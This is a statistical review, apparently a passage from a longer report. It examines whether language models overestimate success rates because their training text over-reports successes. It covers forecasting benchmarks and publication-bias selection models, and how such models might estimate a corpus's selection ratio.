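Studies that ask models to forecast known outcomes avoid that problem. An early example, *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested whether several models could predict which trials would succeed. GPT-3.5 predicted success almost every time. Over roughly 2,200 trials, it recognised 99.8% of the successes and 0.8% of the failures. GPT-4o recognised more than 90% of the successes and either 15% or 21% of the failures (the paper gives both figures), but was tested on only 43 trials. HINT, a model built to predict trial outcomes, recognised 58% of successes and 47% of failures, so it predicted failure much more often but was barely better than chance at telling failures from successes.

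Those language models are several generations old. Their answers have the same limitation as the labels in SoundnessBench, because a model that gave each trial a 55% chance of success would also answer "success" every time.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what an experiment will show, rather than whether it will work. It contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

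This is strong evidence that the models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could not distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones. It isn't evidence of optimism, because a wrong prediction of a temperature or a reaction yield can be too high or too low, and for many experiments neither direction counts as success.

Forecasts in economics look more encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models turn preregistered plans into forecasting questions. Models whose training or knowledge ended before the papers were released then predicted 889 effects from 39 papers released in 2026. The best model had a median error of 0.054 SD and an average error of 0.093 SD, which was substantially better than forecasting no effect every time and better than forecasting the average effect found in other papers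 from the same period.

A median error that small rules out bad exaggeration of most effects, unless the effects themselves were tiny. But the errors are absolute, so a forecast that is 0.05 too high counts the same as one that is 0.05 too low. The test set may also have been filtered, because it includes only registered studies whose results had appeared, and not every question could be answered from the resulting paper. If researchers release null results more slowly or leave them out, a model that expects too many effects will look better here than it would on everything that was registered.

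### Ideas in machine learning

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* comes closest to the question of whether ideas work, and it tests recent models. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 propose, implement and run 288 changes to working programs for eight machine-learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. Five models predicted the new score from the program, its original score and the proposed change. Excluding failed runs and unusable answers left 269 changes.

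Because the competitions score entries differently, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the SD of the actual changes on the same task. They then fitted a line to each model's predictions,

predicted change = intercept + slope × actual change

and reported the slope along with R², the share of the variation that the line explains. The fourth column below is calculated from their figures.

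| Model | R² | Slope | Average actual change per 1σ predicted | Direction predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80σ | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72σ | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68σ | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72σ | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62σ | 69% |

All the slopes are below 1, and the models underestimated the changes that turned out to be large. For an actual gain of 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that the models underestimate the size of changes. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern, because some of what makes a change large is unpredictable, so good forecasts vary less than outcomes do.

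For a calibrated forecaster, ideas predicted to gain 1σ would gain 1σ on average, and the slope in the equation above would equal R². Dividing R² by the slope gives the slope of the reverse line, which is the average actual change in score for each σ of predicted change. This is below 1 for all five models, so by this standard their predictions were somewhat too extreme. Researchers using these forecasts should have shrunk both predicted gains and predicted losses by 20% to 40%.

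The intercept was close to zero for every model, meaning that when an idea made no difference, the models on average predicted no difference. They showed no sign of the general optimism that a filtered corpus might produce. The prompt may have helped, since it included a reminder that changes sometimes make the score worse and an instruction to "predict honestly, negative outcomes included".

The mix of ideas was artificial, however, because Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide range of outcomes. They asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to make it worse while still looking plausible. Of the ideas meant to help, 88% of Fable 5.1's improved the score, as did 62% of Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. So did 15% of the ideas meant to do harm from Fable 5.1 and Astra, and 27% of those from Kimi K3. Averaged over the three models, about 67% of the ideas meant to help improved the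 score. The figure for all the ideas was 43%, which depends on the study's choice to make half of them harmful by intent. The 67% is a real base rate, but only for these models working on programs of middling quality, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The mix matters because the fitted line predicts different errors for different sets of ideas. With an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.61, the average forecast would be 0.61 times the average actual change. If the ideas in some field lowered the score by 0.5σ on average, the model would be too optimistic, predicting a loss of only 0.3σ, and it would be too pessimistic if they raised the score by 0.5σ. This assumes the line would stay the same in the new field, which nobody has checked. The data are public, though, and comparing forecasts with outcomes for just the 144 ideas meant to help would be a small but direct test.

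### What each test can show

The most convincing evidence of overestimation is about effect sizes in simulated experiments. There is much less evidence about how often ideas work. A direct test would ask models for probabilities rather than labels, and would use a complete record, meaning a set of attempts fixed before anyone knew the outcomes and with every outcome available. An example is all the A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product) that a company ran in one year. None of the studies below does both. OptimismBench asked for probabilities, but about invented scenarios.

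| Task | Direction of error | Natural base rate in the test set? | Is the filtered corpus the only plausible cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating preregistered survey experiments (Ashokkumar and colleagues) | Effects about twice too large | Partly: plans came before results, but the archive may not be complete | No: simulated people may vary too little or react too strongly |
| Simulating published experiments (Cui and colleagues) | Too many significant results | No: published studies only | No: low variance can turn null results significant |
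| Judging proposals (Ho and colleagues) | Too many passed, or too few under a strict prompt | No: selected by reviewers' scores | No: prompt wording and missed flaws also matter |
| Proposing hypotheses (Bao and colleagues) | Too few null hypotheses compared with authors | No: preprints only, and no outcomes | No: models may drop any rare kind of hypothesis |
| Forecasting clinical trials (Jin and colleagues) | Nearly all called successes | Unclear | No: yes-or-no answers can hide a correct base rate |
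| Predicting results in natural science (Sehwag and colleagues) | Not measured | No: published studies only | No optimism measured |
| Forecasting effects in economics (Vivalt) | Not measured | Partly: registered studies, but only those with released results | No optimism measured |
| Forecasting changes to machine-learning programs (Bansal and colleagues) | Somewhat too extreme in both directions | No: half the ideas were meant to do harm | No general optimism found |

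## How do selection models estimate what was not published, and how accurately?

Counts of successes and failures in a filtered corpus aren't enough to determine its selection ratio, but published studies also report how large an effect they found and how precisely they measured it. A filter that favours significant results distorts the pattern of these numbers. Meta-analysts, who combine the results of many studies on one question, use selection models to estimate from this distortion how many results are missing. These models describe both the results of all studies, published or not, and each result's chance of publication.

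### Effect sizes and z-scores

Suppose a study compares two groups of 100 people and finds an effect size of 0.2 SD. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is about 0.14 SD. Dividing the effect by the standard error gives a z-score of 1.4. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the treatment does nothing, is 0.16. Significant results, with p-values below 0.05, have z-scores above 1.96 or below −1.96.

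In most of what follows, a success is a significant result in the expected direction, with a z-score above 1.96. The base rate of success is the share of all studies, published or not, that exceed this threshold, not the share of hypotheses that are true.

### The step-function model

Hedges published a widely used selection model in 1992, and Vevea and Hedges extended it in 1995 so that the average effect could depend on features of the studies. One part of the model describes the results studies would report if there were no filter. In *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* (Moss, 2019), true effects vary between studies around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and each estimate differs from its study's true effect by a chance error with standard error σ. If the true effects and the errors are both normally distributed, so are the estimates, with mean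 μ and variance τ² + σ².

The other part is the weight function, w, which gives the relative chance of publication for each p-value. In this model it is a step function that changes only at cut-offs such as 0.05. Only relative chances matter, so the model sets the weight for significant results to 1. If all other results have a weight of 0.1, the selection ratio is 10.

Together, the two parts give the density of published results, meaning how common each z-score should be in print:

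density of z among published results = w(z) × f(z) / A

Here f(z) is the density of z among all studies. Dividing by A = ∫ w(u) f(u) du, the total of weight times density over all possible results, makes the density of published results integrate to 1. If journals publish every significant result, A is also the share of all studies that they publish.

For example, suppose that the z-scores of all studies follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. About 17% of them exceed 1.96. If journals publish all of those and a tenth of the rest, then

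A = 0.169 × 1 + 0.831 × 0.1 = 0.252

and 0.169/0.252, or about 67%, of the published results are significant. The average published z-score is 1.9, almost twice the true average.

A reader who sees only the published results has to work backwards. One rival explanation is that there is no filter and the average z-score is 2.4, which would also make 67% of results significant. But the two explanations predict different patterns:

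| | Average z of 1, selection ratio 10 | Average z of 2.4, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Published results that are significant | 67% | 67% |
| Significant results with z above 3 | 13% | 41% |
| Nonsignificant results with z below 0 | 19% | 2% |
| Change in density at 1.96 | Jumps tenfold | None |
| Base rate of success | 17% | 67% |

Maximum likelihood chooses the average, spread and weights that make the published results most probable. For each study it computes

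ln w(z) + ln f(z) − ln A

and it searches for the values with the highest total. Raising the weight for nonsignificant results makes each published one more probable, but it also raises A, which makes every published result less probable. If the average and spread were already known, the total would peak at the weight that predicts the observed 67%, which is 0.1. In practice, all three have to come from the same published results, which is why the patterns in the table matter.

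In *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*, Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur (2022) fitted a model of this kind to a meta-analysis comparing same-race and mixed-race pairs. For studies of how well the pairs performed, the estimated weight for nonsignificant results was 0.19, a selection ratio of about 5. Correcting for this selection reduced the average advantage of same-race pairs from a correlation of 0.07 to 0.04, which was no longer significant.

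### When the assumed shape is wrong

A jump in the distribution of z-scores at 1.96, the significance threshold, is fairly direct evidence of a filter. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) explain in *Z-Curve Plot* that without a filter, z-scores from many studies should form a smooth distribution, even if the true effects are very different. But the jump only shows how results just above the threshold compare with those just below it. Estimating the total number of missing failures requires extrapolating over the whole nonsignificant range, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

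Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, shows that these estimates can be badly wrong. In one simulation, the z-scores were normally distributed and the filter removed half of the nonsignificant results at random. The step-function model estimated a weight of 0.54, close to the true 0.5. A second simulation also removed half of the nonsignificant results, but the true effects had a skewed distribution, and a study's chance of publication rose gradually with its power (its chance of reaching significance). The model estimated a weight of 1.20, which would mean that journals preferred nonsignificant results. The true average effect was 0, the published average was 0.13, and the model's corrected average was 0.17. Using that weight to correct a success rate would also have moved it in the wrong direction.

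The model's estimate of the second weight was wrong, even though its 95% confidence interval was narrow, from 1.11 to 1.30. Collecting more studies of the same kind would have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

Moss proved that even when the assumption of a normal distribution is correct, no method can guarantee a finite confidence interval for the average effect in Hedges' model, however many studies it includes. The proof uses normal distributions with mean −n and variance n. As n grows, the part above any fixed threshold approaches the same exponential curve, so a mean of −100 with a standard deviation of 10 predicts nearly the same significant results as a mean of −1,000 with a standard deviation of 32. A base rate can't be infinite, but here it falls towards zero as n grows. Analysts can rule out such absurd averages using background knowledge, but not using the published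 results.

### Assuming the strength of the filter

Because the weight is so hard to estimate, some methods let the analyst assume it and then calculate what follows. Mathur and VanderWeele developed one that uses inverse-probability weighting. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, give the example of a filter that makes significant positive results five times as likely to be published as others. Studies without such results are then underrepresented in the literature, and giving each published one five times its usual weight corrects for this.

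The same weights can correct a count of published results. In the earlier example, 1,000 studies lead to 169 published successes and 83 published failures. Counting each failure ten times gives about 830 failures, which recovers the base rate of 17%. This correction uses the odds identity, so it works only if the assumed ratio is right.

An analyst who doesn't know the selection ratio can try several, including the worst case, in which successes are infinitely more likely to be published than failures. The correct average effect would then come from the published failures alone. This can be informative, because a treatment that works should still show some benefit, on average, in studies that narrowly missed significance. But the worst case isn't useful for estimating a base rate, because it always implies that 0% of studies succeed.

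In Copas's models, a study's chance of publication can depend on its precision as well as its result. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a hidden score decides whether a study appears. The score rises with the study's precision and can be correlated with the chance error in its estimate. If that correlation is zero, there is no publication bias. The model's parameters are hard to estimate together, so analysts often fix some of them. In a simpler model from 2013, Copas fixed the overall share of studies that get published and examined how the average effect changes as that share falls.

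Copas and Jackson went further and calculated the largest possible bias without choosing a particular weight function. If all studies have the same total standard deviation σ, and a share p of them is published, then

largest bias in the average = σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹(p) is the z-score that a share p of normal results fall below. In the earlier example, p is 0.25 and σ is 1, so the bound is about 1.27, compared with an actual bias of 0.90. The bound assumes that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues showed that some common selection models break this assumption, and they developed a bound that covers more of them.

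The corresponding bound for a base rate is simple arithmetic. If a quarter of all studies are published and 67% of those succeeded, the base rate lies between 17% (if every unpublished study failed) and 92% (if every one succeeded). Either bound requires the number of unpublished studies, which has to come from outside the published literature. Trial registries can sometimes supply it, and *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) uses them this way.

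### Comparing original studies with replications

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, found a way to estimate the weight function without assuming a shape for the true effects. It needs a set of published studies that other researchers have repeated with the same methods, whatever the new results turned out to be. Without a filter, an original z-score of 2.5 followed by a replication at 1 should be exactly as common as an original at 1 followed by a replication at 2.5. If the first pattern is ten times as common, results near 2.5 must be ten times as likely to be published as results near 1. In general,

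chance of publishing b / chance of publishing a = density of (original b, replication a) / density of (original a, replication b)

Selection models estimate only relative chances of publication, which is enough to calculate a base rate because the overall publication rate cancels out. If the estimates are also normally distributed, the method recovers the distribution of true effects among all studies, which can be used to calculate the share that would succeed.

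Andrews and Kasy applied it to large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology. They estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as others. Scheel's unmatched comparison of standard papers with Registered Reports implies a similar ratio of about 30. Andrews and Kasy's other method needs no replications. It compares precise and imprecise studies, and assumes that precision is unrelated to the true effect. For studies of minimum wages, it suggested that significant negative effects on employment were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. For deworming programmes, the estimate suggested a preference for insignificant results, but it was too uncertain to rule out no preference.

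### Using only the significant results

P-curve and p-uniform use only significant results, so they don't estimate how many failures are missing. For any assumed effect size, an analyst can calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme as each observed one, given that it was significant. These conditional p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the assumed effect size is correct, so both methods estimate the effect size as the one that brings them closest to an even spread.

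van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2016), in *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values*, applied the methods to 25 studies of whether holding something heavy makes people judge issues as more important. An ordinary meta-analysis gave a medium-to-large effect of 0.57. But 23 of the studies were significant, and their p-values averaged 0.028. With no true effect, p-values below 0.05 would average 0.025, so these results looked no stronger than chance findings. P-uniform gave an estimate of −0.18, which van Aert and colleagues recommend treating as zero.

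The methods are inaccurate when true effects vary. In an example from van Aert and colleagues, half of all studies have a true effect of 0, half have a true effect of 1, and every study has a very large sample. All the studies of real effects reach significance, but only 5% of the others do. P-curve then estimates an average effect of 0.95, which is correct for the significant studies but nearly double the average of 0.5 among all studies. Even a perfect estimate of the average effect among significant studies would leave the number of failures unknown.

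Z-curve also uses only the significant results, but it estimates the number of failures. Schimmack, one of its developers, defines the observed discovery rate (ODR) as the share of published tests that are significant. The expected discovery rate (EDR) is the average probability of significance across all the tests researchers ran, published or not. If success means significance in either direction, the EDR estimates the base rate of success.

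To estimate the expected discovery rate (EDR), z-curve treats the significant z-scores as a mixture from studies with different levels of power. Low-powered studies rarely reach significance, and when they do, their z-scores tend to fall just above 1.96. High-powered studies produce more large z-scores. Suppose z-curve estimates that, of 100 significant results, 50 came from studies with 50% power and 50 from studies with 10% power. We would then expect 50 nonsignificant results from the first group and 450 from the second, so the EDR is 100/600, or 17%.

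Schimmack converts the two rates into a weight for nonsignificant results:

w = EDR × (1 − ODR) / (ODR × (1 − EDR))

This is the odds identity rearranged. With an EDR of 17% and an ODR of 67%, w is 0.1 and the selection ratio is 10.

Schimmack also applied z-curve to 862 results on social priming, the idea that subtle cues change people's behaviour without their awareness. The EDR was 23%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 42%. The corresponding selection ratio was about 2.4, but the data were compatible with anything from 1 to 7. A step-function model gave a narrower range of about 1.4 to 2.0, although it measured selection only among results in the expected direction.

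The EDR also implies a minimum share of tested hypotheses that are true. False hypotheses reach significance 5% of the time and true ones at most 100% of the time, so an EDR of 23% requires at least (0.23 − 0.05)/0.95, or 19%, of the hypotheses to be true. The actual share could be much higher if the studies had low power.

### Averaging over several models

In *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2022), Bartoš, Maier and colleagues combine models with six different weight functions, models with no publication bias, and a regression method called PET-PEESE. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so the regression measures how effects grow with the standard error and extrapolates to a study with no sampling error. Their method, RoBMA, then averages all the models, giving more influence to those that predicted the published results better.

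The choice of weight functions can change the conclusion. In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Under an early version of RoBMA, with two weight functions, the data were 98 times more probable if the effect existed than if it didn't. After Bartoš and colleagues added four weight functions that allow for a preference for positive results, the figure fell to 1.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

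Bartoš and Schimmack found a similar problem in 37 trials that tested whether comparing people with others changes their behaviour. Many negative results seemed to be missing, so the distribution of z-scores jumped at zero. A model with a single step at the significance threshold couldn't reproduce that jump. RoBMA includes weight functions with a step at zero, and it reduced the estimated average effect from 0.17 to −0.01. Plotting a model's predicted z-scores over the observed ones can therefore reveal a wrong weight function, at least in the range where some results were published.

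Different methods can also give very different results on the same data. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, reanalysed 291 estimates of how much learning students lost during the pandemic. The uncorrected average was a loss of 0.140 SD. A selection model reduced it to 0.123 and RoBMA to 0.118, but PEESE increased it to 0.245. The worst-case analysis gave a gain of 0.021. Luskova and colleagues trust PEESE less here because the way the studies standardized their results can itself create a link between effects and standard errors.

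### Which methods estimate a base rate

Most of these methods were built to estimate an average effect. Estimating a base rate requires estimating the share of studies above a threshold, which also depends on how much true effects vary and how precise the studies are. If z-scores average 1, the share above 1.96 is 17% when their standard deviation is 1 and 32% when it is 2.

| Method | Main target | Does it give a base rate? |
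|---|---|---|
| Step-function model | Average effect, spread and weights | Indirectly, from the fitted distribution of all results |
| Copas models and bounds | Average effect for an assumed share of unpublished studies | Not usually |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Average effect for an assumed selection ratio | Only if the assumed ratio is right |
| Replication method of Andrews and Kasy | Relative chances of publication | Indirectly, from the distribution of true effects |
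| P-curve and p-uniform | Average effect among significant studies | No |
| Z-curve | Expected discovery rate | Yes, if success means statistical significance |
| RoBMA | Average effect across several models | Indirectly, from the fitted models |

### Accuracy in simulations

Simulations can test estimates of the selection ratio directly, because the researcher knows how many results were removed. Kicinski (2013), in *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses*, tested a Bayesian step-function model on simulated literatures that resembled real sets of clinical trials. When the true ratio was 10, the estimates were off by 4 to 9 on average, depending on the scenario. If 67% of published results are successes, an estimate of 6 instead of 10 gives a base rate of 25%, and an estimate of 14 gives 13%. The model tended to underestimate the ratio when the average effect was small, so its corrected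 base rates would tend to be too high for kinds of attempts that rarely work.

Kicinski also applied the model to 49 real meta-analyses from leading medical journals, each with at least 30 results. The estimated ratio was above 1 in 42 of them and above 3 in eight. The intervals could be very wide. For trials of adding lidocaine to an anaesthetic to make the injection less painful, the interval ran from 2.45 to 141. Dividing published odds of 2 by those limits gives base rates of 45% and 1.4%.

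Schimmack's simulations covered 5,184 combinations of conditions, and the filter usually removed about two thirds of the nonsignificant results. The step-function model's 95% intervals for the strength of the filter contained the true value only about half the time, but this rose to 94% when true effects varied little and the filter was a simple step. Z-curve's intervals contained the true value 97% of the time overall. These results favour a method that Schimmack helped create, and the simulation design had already been used to validate it. Z-curve's intervals were also often wide. In the simulation with skewed effects, its 90% interval for the difference between the ODR and the EDR ran from −5 to 20 percentage points, even with more than 2,000 significant results.

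*Correcting for Bias in Psychology* (Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary meta-analysis with seven corrections, including p-curve, p-uniform and a selection model with one step. The simulated literatures had realistic sample sizes and several levels of publication bias, p-hacking and variation in true effects. According to a co-author's summary in R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, when there was publication bias but no true effect, ordinary meta-analysis found an effect almost every time. So did trim-and-fill, a method that adds imaginary studies until the published results look symmetrical. Without publication bias, ordinary meta-analysis did better than all the corrections, even with some p-hacking. No method did well under all conditions, and Carter and colleagues recommended reporting several, along with the conditions under which each fails.

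Selection models, like the odds identity, assume that results are not altered before publication, so p-hacking biases their estimates. P-hacking produces extra z-scores just above 1.96. Z-curve treats these as the rare successes of studies with low power, so it overestimates the number of missing failures and underestimates the EDR. Estimates of average effects can be too low for a similar reason. Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) reports that p-hacking made every method's estimate too low by 0.1 to 0.2 SD in simulations with the sample sizes that Carter and colleagues used. But van Aert and colleagues showed that some kinds of p-hacking bias p-curve and p-uniform upwards instead, so there is no standard adjustment for p-hacking.

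Selection models may perform worse on real literatures than on simulated ones. Bartoš and colleagues point out that the simulations usually filter results by p-value alone, with a constant chance of publication within each range of p-values, exactly as the models assume. They therefore regard the simulation results as an upper limit on how well the models perform.

### Accuracy against large replications

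Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) tested corrections for publication bias on 15 topics in psychology that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication, in which many laboratories followed the same plan and reported their results whatever they found. The average effect in the meta-analyses was nearly three times as large as in the replications. Trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model did little to reduce this difference.

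Lewis and colleagues accept that the gap is real but dispute the conclusion that the corrections failed. A correction for publication bias should close the gap only if publication bias caused it. To test whether it did, they ran the worst-case analysis on 13 of the meta-analyses, discarding every significant result in the expected direction. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of the meta-analyses the estimate was still larger than the replication's. In those cases, even the strongest preference for significant results could not explain the whole difference.

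They suggest that many of the original studies really had larger effects. Researchers often adapt their materials to the people they study, while large replications tend to use the same materials everywhere. One replication attempt dealt with different people from those in the original study. Nearly all of its laboratories asked participants about Muslims, although they worked in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. Lewis and colleagues also estimated that, in the median meta-analysis, 20% of the true effects were no larger than the replication's average.

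A weakness of Lewis and colleagues' worst-case argument is its assumption that, among nonsignificant results, larger effects were no more likely to be published than smaller ones. If journals prefer a p-value of 0.06 to one of 0.60, or if researchers p-hack without reaching significance, the published nonsignificant results also overstate the effect. Selective reporting could then explain part of the gap that they attribute to real differences.

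The average effects in the meta-analyses had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the replications, so topics with larger published effects usually had larger effects on replication. As with GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments, the ranking of topics was much better than the calibration.

In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used meta-analyses to forecast individual laboratories' results. They ran 81 simulated scenarios and two tests on real replications of infant research. The lead researcher made the forecasts for the real replications without seeing the results, which already existed. Li and colleagues assumed a selection ratio of 4.70, taken from a pooled analysis of meta-analyses in developmental psychology, instead of estimating the ratio from each meta-analysis.

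One real test concerned whether babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults often use with them. Without a correction, the forecast was too high for 89% of the 104 replication results. Inverse-probability weighting reduced this to 53%, close to the ideal 50%, and cut the average error from 0.36 to 0.06 SD. The correction helped much less in the other test, which concerned whether babies prefer characters who help others. The share of forecasts that were too high fell from 61% to 55%, and the average error fell from 0.30 to 0.24. The laboratories found no preference for helpers, with 49% of babies choosing them.

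A selection model fitted directly to each meta-analysis did worse. For baby talk, it raised the average effect from 0.69 to 0.92, further from the replications' average of about 0.35. For helpers, it raised the average from 0.33 to 0.36. Li and colleagues report estimated selection ratios of 2.33 and 1.29, but correcting for a filter that favours significant positive results should have lowered the averages. The figures may instead be weights for nonsignificant results, in which case both are examples of the reversed selection that Schimmack produced in simulation.

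Van Aert and colleagues say selection models need more than 100 estimates, but the meta-analysis of baby talk had only 51. Maier and colleagues warn that the models can be imprecise or fail to produce an answer when few results fall on one side of a cut-off. A ratio estimated from many meta-analyses avoids this problem, but it can be wrong for any particular meta-analysis. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the corrected forecasts did well partly because they gave the method the true ratio.

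Selection models have passed one test on real data where they should have found no publication bias. Maier and colleagues describe an analysis of 28 sets of replications that journals had agreed to publish before the results were known. Selection models found no evidence of bias in any set, while a common test based on the link between effects and standard errors found it in nine. However, a method that rarely detects publication bias would also pass, and Schimmack found that selection models often miss it when true effects vary.

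The comparisons with replications all concern average effects. The evidence that these methods can estimate base rates comes from simulations, such as those of Kicinski and Schimmack. The TESS archive could be used to test them on real data, because the results of its unpublished studies are known, but journals published only 66 of its studies with strong or null results. Those are probably too few to fit a selection model, and the studies cover many unrelated questions, so their true effects are likely to vary widely.

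## Can a selection model be fitted to a training corpus?

Meta-analysts usually fit a selection model to a few dozen studies of one question. A training corpus holds millions of documents about every kind of attempt, and their authors rarely meant them to serve as data. Fitting a selection model to a corpus would take five steps:

1. Define an attempt and its success. For drugs, an attempt might be a registered trial, and a success a significant benefit on the trial's main outcome.
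2. Extract each attempt's outcome from the documents, along with any effect size, standard error or p-value, and merge documents about the same attempt.
3. Group attempts that probably passed through similar filters, for example by field, decade and sponsor.
4. Fit a weight function to each group, using the likelihood from the previous section.
5. Turn the weights into a selection ratio for each group, and divide the group's reported odds of success by it.

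The first step is hard because failures differ in kind. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, distinguishes failures caused by a flawed method, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where no one can tell which occurred. A base rate for projects that deliver should count all three as failures, but a base rate for hypotheses that are true should not count all three.

### Results from 100,000 political science articles

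The nearest real example is *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026), which covers one discipline. The study used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to process the text of 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 political science journals and classify each abstract as reporting null results, significant results or both.

Briggs and colleagues checked the extraction by comparing the model with trained graduate students on a sample of articles. A professor settled disagreements without knowing who had given which answer. Across all recorded features, the model found about 17 percentage points more of those that were present than the students did (interval 2 to 35), at roughly a thousandth of the cost. So the second step looks feasible, at least for journal articles.

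Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and only 1.7% reported nothing but null results. To work out what this implies about the filter, Briggs and colleagues assumed that 75% of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time, and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses reach significance anyway. Each test then has a 20% chance of being significant:

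0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20

They also assumed that a typical study runs five independent tests. The chance that all five are null is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about a third of studies should find nothing significant. If every study with a significant result is reported, a study with only null results must have a 3.8% chance of appearing with a null result in its abstract. Studies with a significant result are then about 26 times as likely to appear. Within those studies, each null result had about a 5% chance of being mentioned in the abstract.

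This filter is much stronger than the one in the TESS archive, where the ratio is 3. One reason is that a null result counts as unreported if it appears in an article's tables but not its abstract. Training on full articles would include that result, unlike training mostly on abstracts.

The larger problem is that the calculation runs in the wrong direction for correcting a model. Briggs and colleagues assumed how often tests succeed and worked out the filter. Dividing the published odds by 26 would simply return the 67% of studies that they had assumed would find something. Their equation gives quite different answers under other assumptions:

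| Tests per study | Chance that a test is significant | Studies with a significant result | Implied selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 26 |
| 5 | 27.5% | 80% | 14 |
| 5 | 9.5% | 39% | 85 |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | about 100 |
| 10 | 20% | 89% | 7 |

Every row reproduces the published share of null-only abstracts. Briggs and colleagues are right that selection is strong under any reasonable assumption, since even the lowest ratio is 7. But the base rate could be anywhere from 36% to 89%.

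### What the text leaves out

The table is an example of a general problem. The odds identity is one equation with two unknowns, the base rate and the selection ratio, so any base rate fits with some selection ratio. If the corpus contains only successes, even the reported odds are missing, and 120 success stories could have come from 150 attempts or 150,000.

Selection models work better because filtering detectably changes the distribution of z-scores. But a company's case study or a founder's memoir has no standard error, so no z-score can be calculated from it. The fourth step therefore works only for quantitative research, and only to the extent that the documents report their statistics completely.

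Another difficulty is that a language model learns from documents, and one study can appear in many. A successful trial may lead to a journal article, a press release and twenty news stories, and a failed one to a single registry entry. Analysts need to merge these copies before fitting a weight function, because they aren't independent evidence. But they need to count every copy when correcting the model, because it was trained on all of them. If each reported success produces three times as many documents as each reported failure, the ratio of successes to failures is three times as high in the documents as in the reported studies.

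Other filters follow publication. If each stage depends only on the outcome, their ratios multiply:

**ratio in the corpus = writing up × publication × copies and citations × web crawling × data curation**

In the TESS archive, the first two stages favoured successes by factors of about 2.7 and 1.1. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) examined how these biases build on each other in research on depression treatments. The last two stages are largely unmeasured. Crawlers miss articles behind paywalls, and developers remove duplicates and text they judge to be of low quality, but it isn't obvious whether these choices favour successes or failures. Even small biases would matter, because three further stages that each favoured successes by a factor of 1.5 would more than triple the ratio.

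### Sharing a weight function between fields

One way to narrow the range of answers is to assume a shape for the distribution of results, but Schimmack's simulations showed that a wrong shape can even reverse the estimated direction of the filter. Another way is to assume that similar fields share a filter, which lets researchers analyse many small literatures together.

Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011), in *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon for Multiple Datasets*, fitted a selection model to 1,167 results on whether 102 genetic markers are associated with Alzheimer's disease. Most markers had too few studies to fit a weight function for each marker separately, so they let each marker have its own average effect and spread but fitted the same weights to all of them.

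With that many results, they could also estimate separate weights for first and later studies of a marker. Nonsignificant results were 44% as likely to be published as significant ones in first studies (95% interval 32% to 63%) and 84% as likely in later studies (66% to 107%), so the selection ratios are about 2.3 and 1.2. A single weight for all studies gave a ratio of 1.4, which is too low for first studies, the closest match to a question about whether a new idea will work.

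Even with pooling, the estimate depended on assumptions. The ratio of 1.4 came from a model in which a marker's true effect could vary between studies. When Pfeiffer and colleagues assumed that the effect was the same in every study, the ratio rose to about 2.5, because the filter was then the only explanation for the extreme results.

When they recalculated every result from the raw counts, the weights changed most at a z-score of 1.64 instead of the usual 1.96. They think this happened because the original researchers often adjusted for age or picked out subgroups, which made the published p-values lower than the recalculated ones. A selection model for a corpus should therefore use the reported p-values, since authors and editors responded to those.

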